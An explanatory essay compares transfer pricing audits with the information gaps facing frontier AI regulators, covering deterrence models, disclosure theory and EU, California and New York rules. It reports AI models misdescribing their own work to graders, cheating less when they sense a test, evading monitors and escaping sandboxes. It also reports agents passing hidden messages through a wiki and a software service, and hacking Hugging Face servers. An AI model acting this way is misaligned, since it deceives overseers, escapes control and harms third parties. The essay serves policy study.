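# Information asymmetry between AI developers and their regulators, and what transfer pricing audits teach about it

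## What transfer pricing is, and why AI regulators face a similar problem

A multinational group is a set of companies under common control that operates in two or more countries. Each country taxes the group's companies on its territory separately, based on each company's own profit. These companies constantly trade with one another. For example, a factory in one country sells parts to a sister company that assembles them in another, and head office bills the subsidiaries for accounting and personnel work. A finance company lends to the rest of the group, and a company that owns a patent or a brand charges the others for using it. The price that one company in a group charges another is a transfer price.

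A transfer price is a cost to the company that pays it and income to the company that receives it. Raising the price moves profit from the payer to the recipient without changing what the group as a whole makes, sells or earns. If the recipient is in a country with a lower tax rate, the group's total tax bill falls. Profit shifting means moving taxable profit to low-tax countries, and companies commonly do it by choosing convenient transfer prices.

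A corporate group may set an unusual price for reasons other than avoiding tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, writes the standard guidance in this field. Its *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (OECD, 2022) caution tax authorities against assuming that groups have manipulated their profits. A group has to price an internal sale even when there is no market price to use. Customs duties and exchange controls also affect prices, and a local manager who cares about the subsidiary's results may bargain as hard with a sister company as with an unrelated one.

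Still, tax plays a part. *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2023) used Chilean tax records to compare what firms paid their foreign affiliates with what they paid unrelated companies abroad. For each percentage point a country's tax rate fell, payments to affiliates there rose by 4.5 to 4.9 percent relative to payments to unrelated companies, which did not respond to the tax rate. Some of this increase may be legal planning and some illegal manipulation, but these data cannot be used to separate the two.

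Global estimates are larger and rougher. According to Agence Europe, the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimated that $1 trillion in profit was shifted to tax havens in 2022, a tax loss equivalent to almost 10% of the corporate tax that governments collect worldwide. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026) reports only "suggestive evidence" that profits and real activity are in different places, and adds that high inflation may have distorted the figures for 2023. The sums matter because large multinationals supplied on average 44.5% of corporate tax revenue in 2023 in the 60 jurisdictions with data.

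### The arm's-length principle

The standard remedy is the arm's-length principle, under which a transfer price should be what unrelated companies would have agreed. Its authoritative wording is in Article 9 of the OECD's model tax treaty. If affiliates deal on terms that independent companies would not have accepted, and one earns less as a result, its country may tax the profit it would otherwise have made. The rule applies even if nobody meant to save tax.

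The OECD's guidelines are not themselves law, so governments give the principle legal force through their own statutes and through bilateral treaties, many of which build on the OECD model. The United Nations' model treaty contains the same principle. The OECD wants one rule everywhere because two countries that price the same sale differently can tax the same profit twice. It is still adding to the rules and aims to finish new guidance on services within corporate groups by 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Aims to Finalize New Intragroup Services Guidance by 2027* (2026). Many countries outside the OECD apply much the same rules but have less say in writing them. Governments are now negotiating a UN tax convention meant to give these countries more say, as Bajpai (2026) explains in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*.

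### A royalty, worked through

Suppose a group earns 100 in country A, which taxes profit at 25%. An affiliate in country B, which taxes profit at 5%, owns the patent behind the product and charges the company in A a royalty for using it. If the affiliate has no costs, the group's tax depends on the royalty as follows.

| Royalty | Profit left in A | Tax in A (25%) | Tax in B (5%) | Group's total tax |
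|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 30 | 70 | 17.5 | 1.5 | 19 |
| 80 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Each unit of royalty is taxed at 5% instead of 25%, which saves the group 0.20. Suppose unrelated companies would have agreed on a royalty of 30. By charging 80 instead, the group pays 9 in tax when it should have paid 19. Country A loses more than the group saves, because it collects 5 instead of 17.5. Country B collects 2.5 more than it should, so it has little reason to complain.

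If the tax authority in A finds out, it can recompute the company's profit with a royalty of 30 and collect the missing 12.5. The group will then ask country B to refund the extra 2.5 it collected. B can refuse unless an arbitration ruling binds it. If it does, the group pays 21.5, which is more than it would have owed had it charged the right price from the start. This is why the OECD wants both countries to accept the same figure.

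A newer rule has reduced the incentive to overcharge but not removed it. Under an OECD-brokered international agreement, many countries now apply a minimum tax of 15% to large groups. If some country tops up the affiliate's tax from 5% to 15%, the total comes to 17 with a royalty of 80 and 22 with a royalty of 30, so overcharging gains the group 5 instead of 10. American groups have had special treatment since a deal in January 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power* (2026) calls pragmatic but limited. They are exempt from two backstop taxes, but not from the minimum taxes that dozens of countries levy at home, as the FACT Coalition, an American organization that campaigns for financial transparency, points out.

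### Why nobody can look up the right royalty

Everything above hangs on the number 30, which the example simply stipulated. A real auditor has to find it.

Sometimes this is easy. If a mining company sells copper to its own affiliate, the auditor can check what unrelated buyers paid for copper that week. Ordinary loans can be checked in a similar way. The OECD says that the arm's-length principle works effectively in "the vast majority of cases", though it is judging a standard it promotes. It also concedes that the principle is hard to apply to highly specialised goods and services and to unique intangibles, which are assets without physical form, such as patents, brands, software and know-how.

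Intangibles are hard to price even when the records are in order. A valuable patent is valuable largely because nobody else has one like it, and a group may never license its best technology to a rival. Bustos and colleagues note that many transactions in intangibles never take place between unrelated parties, so there is no market price to observe. Where a similar licence does exist, its terms may be confidential, and the two intangibles may differ widely in the profit they can generate.

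Without a price to copy, both sides have to estimate the intangible's value. A common method is to forecast the income it will bring in each year and then discount it, which means reducing future income to account for delay and risk. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. A patent that brings in 10 a year for twenty years is worth about 98 today at a discount rate of 8%. If it lasts only ten years and the rate is 12%, it is worth about 57. Either pair of assumptions could be reasonable. Which one fits depends on how soon a competitor will catch up and how risky the product is, and the people best placed to judge that work for the company.

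Even a good analysis seldom yields one number. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tells its auditors in *Development of IRC 482 Cases* (2023) that arm's-length results are "rarely a precise answer". The method often gives a range, and auditors should accept a company's result if it falls inside that range. Suppose the evidence in the example supports any royalty from 20 to 45. The group can then charge 45 and pay 16 in total tax, instead of the 21 it would pay with a royalty of 20, and no auditor will object.

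### What the auditor can do, and what the company knows

Tax auditors can demand a lot of information from a company. At the IRS, a team that includes revenue agents, an economist and a tax law specialist starts with the tax return and public filings, and compares the company's profit ratios with those of its industry. It then asks for the company's own study justifying its prices, which the company must hand over within 30 days if it wants protection from certain penalties. Next, the team requests contracts, board minutes and e-mails between affiliates, interviews people and visits sites. The IRS can also issue summonses, according to a summary of an audit guide by the accounting firm EY (2018).

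If the team decides that the price is wrong, it first asks the company to acknowledge the facts in writing. It then proposes an adjustment, which recalculates taxable profit as if the company had used an arm's-length price. The company can contest the adjustment at the agency's appeals office and then in court. In OECD countries, penalties for underpaid tax usually range from 10% to 200% of the shortfall. The tax authority bears the burden of proof in most jurisdictions, so it needs evidence to defend an adjustment.

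Nearly all of these powers depend on the auditor knowing what to ask for. The company knows which forecasts its managers used, what its engineers expected of the patent, and why it moved the patent to country B when it did. This knowledge is spread across people within the company. The IRS warns its teams that a company's tax department may not know all the relevant facts, and advises them to talk to people from the business itself.

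The OECD describes a typical case in which a group transfers an intangible that is still early in development to an affiliate at a low royalty, and the product later succeeds. When the auditor arrives some years later, the group says that nobody could have foreseen the success. That may be true, but to test the claim, the auditor needs to know what the group could reasonably have foreseen at the time. On this, the OECD writes, tax administrations are "largely dependent on the insights and information provided by that taxpayer". The OECD calls this information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows, or can understand, something relevant that the other cannot. The group may never have made a careful forecast, because a sale between its own companies did not require one. In that case, the auditor's legal powers don't help, because there is no written forecast to obtain.

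Tax authorities also have some information that companies lack. Thomas Herr, who leads transfer pricing services in a practice at the accounting firm KPMG, argues in Bloomberg Tax's *AI May Take Transfer Pricing Up a Notch but Carries Some Risk* (2024) that they can draw on the confidential filings of many taxpayers, along with customs and payment data. The point is fair, even though Herr's clients are companies that tax authorities audit. But Herr adds that authorities have not always used the data well, and that in July 2023 even the IRS was 190 people short in its transfer pricing practice. Tax authorities in poorer countries are much less well equipped.

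### Frontier developers and their regulators

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. These companies choose the data that goes into a model, run the training, and test the result for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They also use their models internally, sometimes well before releasing them to the public.

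The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, has the clearest formal powers over AI developers of any regulator. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) counts these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from a developer, have independent experts evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Governments elsewhere are building their ability to test models, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong with the EU to an international network that is developing shared evaluation methods.

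A transfer pricing auditor would recognise most of this list: the document request, the inspection, the power to impose a different outcome, and the penalty. The auditor would also recognise the difficulty. No one can look up whether a model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, just as no one can look up the value of a unique patent, so someone has to estimate it. The developer usually makes the first estimate, using tests it chose on a model it built, and the result can depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the dangerous ability. A regulator who doubts the result needs the test records, people who can read them, and some way to check the developer's account of why they are reassuring. The developer already has the records and the people. The AI Office is short of staff for its task, and Christoph reports that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. If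 the developer never ran the relevant test, the regulator is in the same position as the auditor faced with the missing forecast.

Tax authorities have spent decades trying to get usable information from companies that understand their own affairs far better than any official does, and economists have measured some of the results. The comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because a government can collect unpaid tax years later but cannot always undo the harm from a dangerous model. We can still ask which tools produced reliable disclosures for the weaker tax authorities, and whether the same tools would work for AI regulators. Reliable disclosures are true, complete on what matters, comparable across firms and usable by the officials who receive them. The tools to consider are standard reports, documentation duties, advance agreements, training programmes for auditors, outside experts,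 information from third parties, judgement by results, and simpler rules that need less information.

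## What information asymmetry is, and when a disclosure is reliable

A regulator can lack information because of hidden facts, hidden conduct, a gap in skill, or ignorance that it shares with the firm. A tool that helps with one of these problems may be useless against another.

Hidden facts are things the firm knows and the regulator doesn't. In the royalty example, the group's managers know what they expected the patent to earn, but the auditor doesn't until someone hands over the forecast. Likewise, a frontier developer knows which models its own staff are using. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released model generates user reports, press coverage and outside research, while a model used only internally generates none of these. A regulator may have the power to demand any document about such a model and still not know that the model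 exists.

Hidden conduct is what the firm does out of sight. A group may say that employees in country B manage the patent, which would justify paying the affiliate there a large royalty. The auditor can read the contract, but the engineers who make the decisions may sit in country A. A developer may promise in a published safety framework to run certain tests before staff start using a new model. The regulator can read the promise and still not know whether anyone ran the tests.

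When the gap is one of skill, the regulator has the document but cannot judge it. An auditor may hold the full valuation of a patent, with its ten-year life and 12% discount rate, and be unable to tell whether a competitor would catch up in ten years. AI test records can be just as hard to read, even for people who work with them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by the pseudonymous author peralice (2026), describes running Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on tests designed to tempt it into cheating. Automatic graders flagged some runs, and on a first skim the flags looked like grading errors because the model's explanations were plausible. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. The post is tentative and covers a couple of days' work, but peralice had the complete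 record and still almost drew the wrong conclusion.

Shared ignorance means that the firm doesn't know either. When a group transfers the patent on an untested drug, nobody knows whether the drug will work, so a tax authority can't find out by requesting documents. Some of this ignorance is unavoidable, but a group can also choose it, for example by never making a forecast because it doesn't want one on file.

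### What developers do not know about their own models

Developers train models on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so they learn what a model does largely by testing and watching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended. Developers therefore use monitors, often AI models themselves, which read an agent's actions and written reasoning and flag anything that looks wrong.

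Monitoring is getting harder because models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives the institute's main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the problems solved by the best earlier model.

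In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

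*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these figures, finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The pace of some of these changes surprised even researchers who study monitorability full time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models which predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that later stages of training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

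Test results can also be unreliable because a model may act differently when tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Considering this does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but sometimes it seems to. When peralice added one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%.

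That would make test results look too good. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and a wrong description of the purpose pushed the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. A safety score can therefore be too good or too bad, and the developer may not know which. In that case, a regulator could not find out from the developer's files either.

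### Reliable disclosure and three hard cases

A reliable disclosure has to be true, complete, comparable and usable. It is complete if it omits nothing that would change the regulator's decision, and comparable if another firm in the same position would have reported the same thing. It is usable if the officials who receive it can draw the right conclusion from it in the time they have.

A report can be true and still mislead. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability five times. The model's real average is 60 points, and the results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3. If the developer reports only the lowest result, the reported score will be about 56.5 on average. The report is incomplete, because the other four runs would have changed a reader's estimate of the model's ability. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI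 market with a commercial version of this selective reporting, in which the published score is always the best result so far.

A real score can mislead even when the developer has not selected which results to report. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A score that included those answers would count them accurately but would not be a valid measure of research skill. Anthropic published this explanation, as a complete disclosure requires.

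A complete report is also unreliable if its readers can't use it. A developer could hide the one page that matters among a million pages of test transcripts. The same transcripts might be a reliable disclosure to AISI but an unreliable one to a small agency with two technical staff. Summaries are easier to use but harder to check. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York laws on frontier AI require summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data.

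A disclosure can also be unreliable because of honest error. Suppose a developer tests carefully but wrongly concludes that its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack. The developer's motives matter in deciding whom to punish, but a regulator who relies on the report makes the same bad decision whatever they were. Tax researchers often measure evasion without regard to intent. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, for example, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) count intentional and unintentional underreporting together.

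### When hiding a problem pays

Punishment can only influence what a firm does about problems it knows of or could have looked for. The standard model of how punishment deters comes from tax. *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) treated the taxpayer as an investor choosing between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is safe because the tax on it is certain. Undeclared income is risky because it escapes tax if nobody notices it but bears a higher penalty rate if somebody does. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* derives the condition for cheating: a taxpayer hides some income if the tax rate is higher than the penalty rate multiplied by the probability of detection. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding some income pays whenever the probability of detection is below one half.

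The same reasoning can be adapted to a firm with a problem to hide. Assume that the firm is risk-neutral, so that it cares only about its average result. Hiding the problem gains it G. The regulator examines the firm with probability p, and an examiner who has the records recognises the problem with probability q. The chance of discovery is then pq. If the examiner discovers the problem, the firm loses the gain and also pays a fine F. On average, hiding is worth

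(1 − pq) × G − pq × F = G − pq × (G + F).

Hiding pays when this is positive, which is when pq is below G/(G + F). Suppose the gain is 100 and the fine is 40. Honesty is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeds 100/140, or about 71%. If the regulator examines every firm but recognises only three problems in ten, hiding is worth 58 on average. The fine would have to reach about 233 to deter it.

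| Chance of examination (p) | Chance of recognition (q) | Average gain from hiding, with a fine of 40 | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 79 | 567 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 58 | 233 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 44 | 150 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −12 | 25 |

Access to firms deters little unless examiners have the skill to find problems. Once the regulator examines every firm, p, the chance of being examined, cannot rise any further, and only better examiners or a larger fine will help. Skill also deters little without access, since even a brilliant examiner who sees one firm in ten finds at most one problem in ten. A regulator can examine all the frontier developers because there are only a handful, while a tax authority cannot examine all of its thousands of multinationals. For AI regulators, q, the chance that an examination finds a problem, is therefore likely to be harder to raise than p.

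The value of 0.3 is invented, but audits can do at least that badly. Guyton and colleagues studied random audits of 105,167 American taxpayers for the years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found 4% to 5% of income unreported across most of the income distribution, but less than 1% among the richest 0.01%. That lower figure reflects evasion the auditors missed, not unusual honesty. Some people had disclosed hidden offshore assets during separate enforcement drives, and random audits of these people had rarely detected the evasion. Separate audits of one type of private business found about 20% of net income unreported, roughly five times what audits of individual owners had found.

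The taxpayers in the study were wealthy individuals, not multinationals, and the researchers attribute what the audits missed to the procedures of the time. Catching more would have taken some mix of information, resources and specialised staff, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of skill. It does show that an auditor can examine a taxpayer and miss most of what is wrong.

Firms can also pay to make q smaller. In the last row of the table, hiding loses the firm 12, so honesty is the better choice. If the firm could spend money to lower q from 0.8 to 0.3, hiding would gain it 58 before the cost of concealment, so it would pay up to 58 for the reduction. Guyton and colleagues add a similar option to the original tax model and find that it appeals most to people with high incomes, partly because they face more audits. A developer might be able to lower q just by running a weak test or making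 a habit of not writing things down.

The model treats discovery as equivalent to conviction, as Sandmo says the original does. If half of the regulator's findings failed in court, the fine needed in the second row would rise from 233 to 567. The model also leaves out factors that can help the regulator. Firms respond to the chance of discovery they perceive, and Sandmo cites evidence that taxpayers may overestimate it. Sandmo also notes that evasion can bring taxpayers social stigma and a bad conscience. For a firm, lost customers and resignations would work like a larger fine. A developer that expected a scandal to cost it 200, on top of a fine of 40, would face a total loss of 240, just enough to deter it in the second row.

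A fine can't make a firm reveal what it doesn't know. A fine for knowingly hiding a problem may make things worse, because a firm can avoid it by never running the test that would find the problem.

### Would firms disclose without being forced to?

According to a well-known argument, good firms will disclose their quality voluntarily, and the silence of the rest will reveal that they are worse. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman developed the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom developed it separately in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

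Imagine five developers whose models have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If everyone is silent, customers assume the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 therefore publish their scores. The average of those who remain silent is now 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The average then falls to 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, so customers can work out its score.

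For this to work, each developer has to know its own score, and customers have to know that it does. Anyone must be able to check a published score, so that a developer can withhold its score but cannot lie about it. Publishing has to be free. Customers must also notice when a developer doesn't publish, assume the worst and take their business elsewhere.

The assumption about knowledge fails most easily. Suppose each developer has only an even chance of having run the test, whatever its true score, and cannot prove it if it hasn't. Some silent developers then have no result to publish, and their average true score is 60. If the tested developers with scores of 20 and 40 also stay silent, customers will estimate a silent developer's score at about 51. That is better for both developers than publishing their real scores, so they stay silent and the unravelling stops. The evidence on monitoring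 suggests that AI developers can believably claim ignorance, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to test so that it can still make that claim.

It is just as doubtful that readers can check a disclosure, because a reader without the skill to assess a safety claim cannot tell a well-founded score from an inflated one. Publishing can also harm the developer or the public, since details of a dangerous capability can help rivals or attackers. And a company loses nothing by staying silent about internal deployment if nobody outside knows it is happening. In tax, a group that volunteered the weaknesses in its own royalty would mainly risk a larger tax bill.

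Still, developers sometimes publish bad news. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and that OpenAI reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. This fits the unravelling argument rather well, since AISI was also testing these companies' models and silence would have been conspicuous. But the companies may have had other reasons, such as wanting outside researchers to work on the problem.

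### Deciding what to check

If firms won't reveal everything and checking is expensive, a regulator has to choose which reports to check. Robert Townsend analysed a similar choice in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). An investor finances a project but can learn what it earned only by paying for an inspection. In the basic version, the best contract looks like a loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, say 50, and the investor inspects only if the borrower says it cannot pay. A borrower that earned 80 gains nothing by claiming 70, because it owes 50 either way, and claiming 30 brings an inspection. The lesson for regulators is to check the reports that would reduce what a firm has to pay or do, which are reports of low profit for a tax authority and reports of low risk for an AI regulator. But Townsend's inspector always discovers the truth, which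 amounts to setting q at 1.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It assumes that a developer is more optimistic about its product than the rest of society, and that the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. The paper first shows that charging the developer for any harm it causes is not enough. Suppose releasing a model is worth 30 to the developer, which expects harm of 10, while society expects 50. The developer expects to pay only 10, so it releases the model. A tax set in advance can correct the decision on full release, but it may lead the developer to experiment too much beforehand.

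In their solution, the regulator decides in two stages. It first either approves the full release or orders a trial on a limited number of users, which it sets. After a trial, it uses the results to approve the full release or withdraw the AI model. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society without the regulator having to find out what the developer privately believes.

The trial replaces disclosure, so much depends on it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that any information it produces is public and that the regulator can reverse the initial release without lasting harm. They also leave out the possibility that the product behaves differently because it is on trial, which peralice seems to have observed in Claude Fable 5.2.

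## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and what regulators can check

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator learn about a risky AI model by watching a limited release. The main frontier AI laws as of December 2026, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely instead on what developers report. All three require developers to describe their safety work and report some accidents, but only the EU law lets the regulator examine the model itself. The laws' size thresholds depend partly on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough guide to its capability.

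| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million and models of 10²⁶ operations or more | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 5 or 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
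| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| Underlying test data | Detailed reports on released models, and more on request | Summaries only | Summaries only |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. TechStory puts the threshold for these extra duties at 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, which may be well before release.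 Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office is meant to use its powers in stages, as Christoph explains. It starts by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can then order changes or a withdrawal, though the developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

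Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that this maximum also applies to incomplete information, which matches the wording of Article 101. Christoph, however, gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access.

Before August, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission can now insist on access, but it calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice".

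Much of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

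A signatory writes a safety framework and, when it puts a model on the market, gives the AI Office a Model Report with detailed test results. But Kwon and Casper point out that the developer itself decides how to divide risks into tiers and which risks are acceptable. It also judges whether a change to the model has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety. If so, it must reassess the model.

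### California and New York

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with at least 10²⁶ operations (McKay, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model.

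Every three months, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, as Cal OES quotes the law. A developer that had made no assessment might have nothing to summarise, just as a corporate group that never made a forecast has none to give tax auditors. Kwon and Casper find nothing in the law that would let the agency check a summary against the company's test data or incident logs.

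For example, a company might assess a model in January, then spend February retraining it daily, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the model may be able to do a lot more. But if the company considers each change immaterial, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

New York's provisions are nearly the same but take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register with the state, renew every two years, and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires an independent audit, though Illinois will from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

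The state fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and a company with revenue of $500 million takes in more than that in a day. If hiding a problem is worth $10 million to the company, then by the formula in the previous section, a $1 million fine deters it only if the chance of discovery is above 91%. For a $15 million fine, roughly the EU maximum for a company of this size, the chance only has to be above 40%. A company that broke the law repeatedly could pay several fines, and bad publicity may cost it more than any of them.

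### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It headed them "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to a news report, *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

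Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects companies to have worked out whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, written the required documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about testing, risk reduction, incidents and cybersecurity. Because it put similar questions to thirty companies at once, the answers should be easier to compare than the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

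In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a trend that AISI has measured. The companies' answers are not public. In the same issue, Uuk summarises an open letter urging EU leaders to fully enforce the rules by following the requests for information with evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission had apparently taken none of these steps by late November.

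The Commission has received at least one incident report. OpenAI filed it after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

It is unclear whether the report was late. According to The Next Web, the Code gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the agents measurably harmed anyone, so these deadlines may not have applied.

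### Needing information in order to ask for it

A regulator normally first establishes that a company's activity falls under the law, then demands information, judges whether the company complies and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails at the first step when a model is deployed internally. To show that the law covers the model, the regulator has to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and whether staff are using it. But the regulator can't compel the company to reveal these facts until it has shown that the law applies.

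Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress that would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could break the law with a powerful internal model for years without outsiders noticing.

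In practice, regulators have some ways to learn which developers and models to ask about. OpenAI and Anthropic are well known, and New York's register should identify less famous developers. The EU's duty to notify covers models still in development. The Commission can also put a broad question to every developer it knows of, as it did in August, without knowing what the answers will contain. It's much harder to check that a developer's list of internal models is complete. Tax authorities have an advantage here, because the local subsidiary they want to audit files a return.

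It is also unclear when these laws apply to models used inside the company. In California and New York, a developer must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act covers most internal models, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". According to The Next Web, however, the Act's duties on systemic risk start only when a model goes on the market. Even if Kwon and Casper are right, the main document the AI Office receives about an internal model is the safety framework, which describes the developer's procedures in general terms and gives no test results.

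### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the case shows fairly well what the rules on internal models can do.

OpenAI switched off some safeguards and used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet. But OpenAI reports that agents found a way to leave each other messages in a service that supplied them with software, then got online through a flaw in the same service. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production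 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

There had been signs of trouble for two months:

- In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the software service. An internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop.
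- On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and tightened access. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
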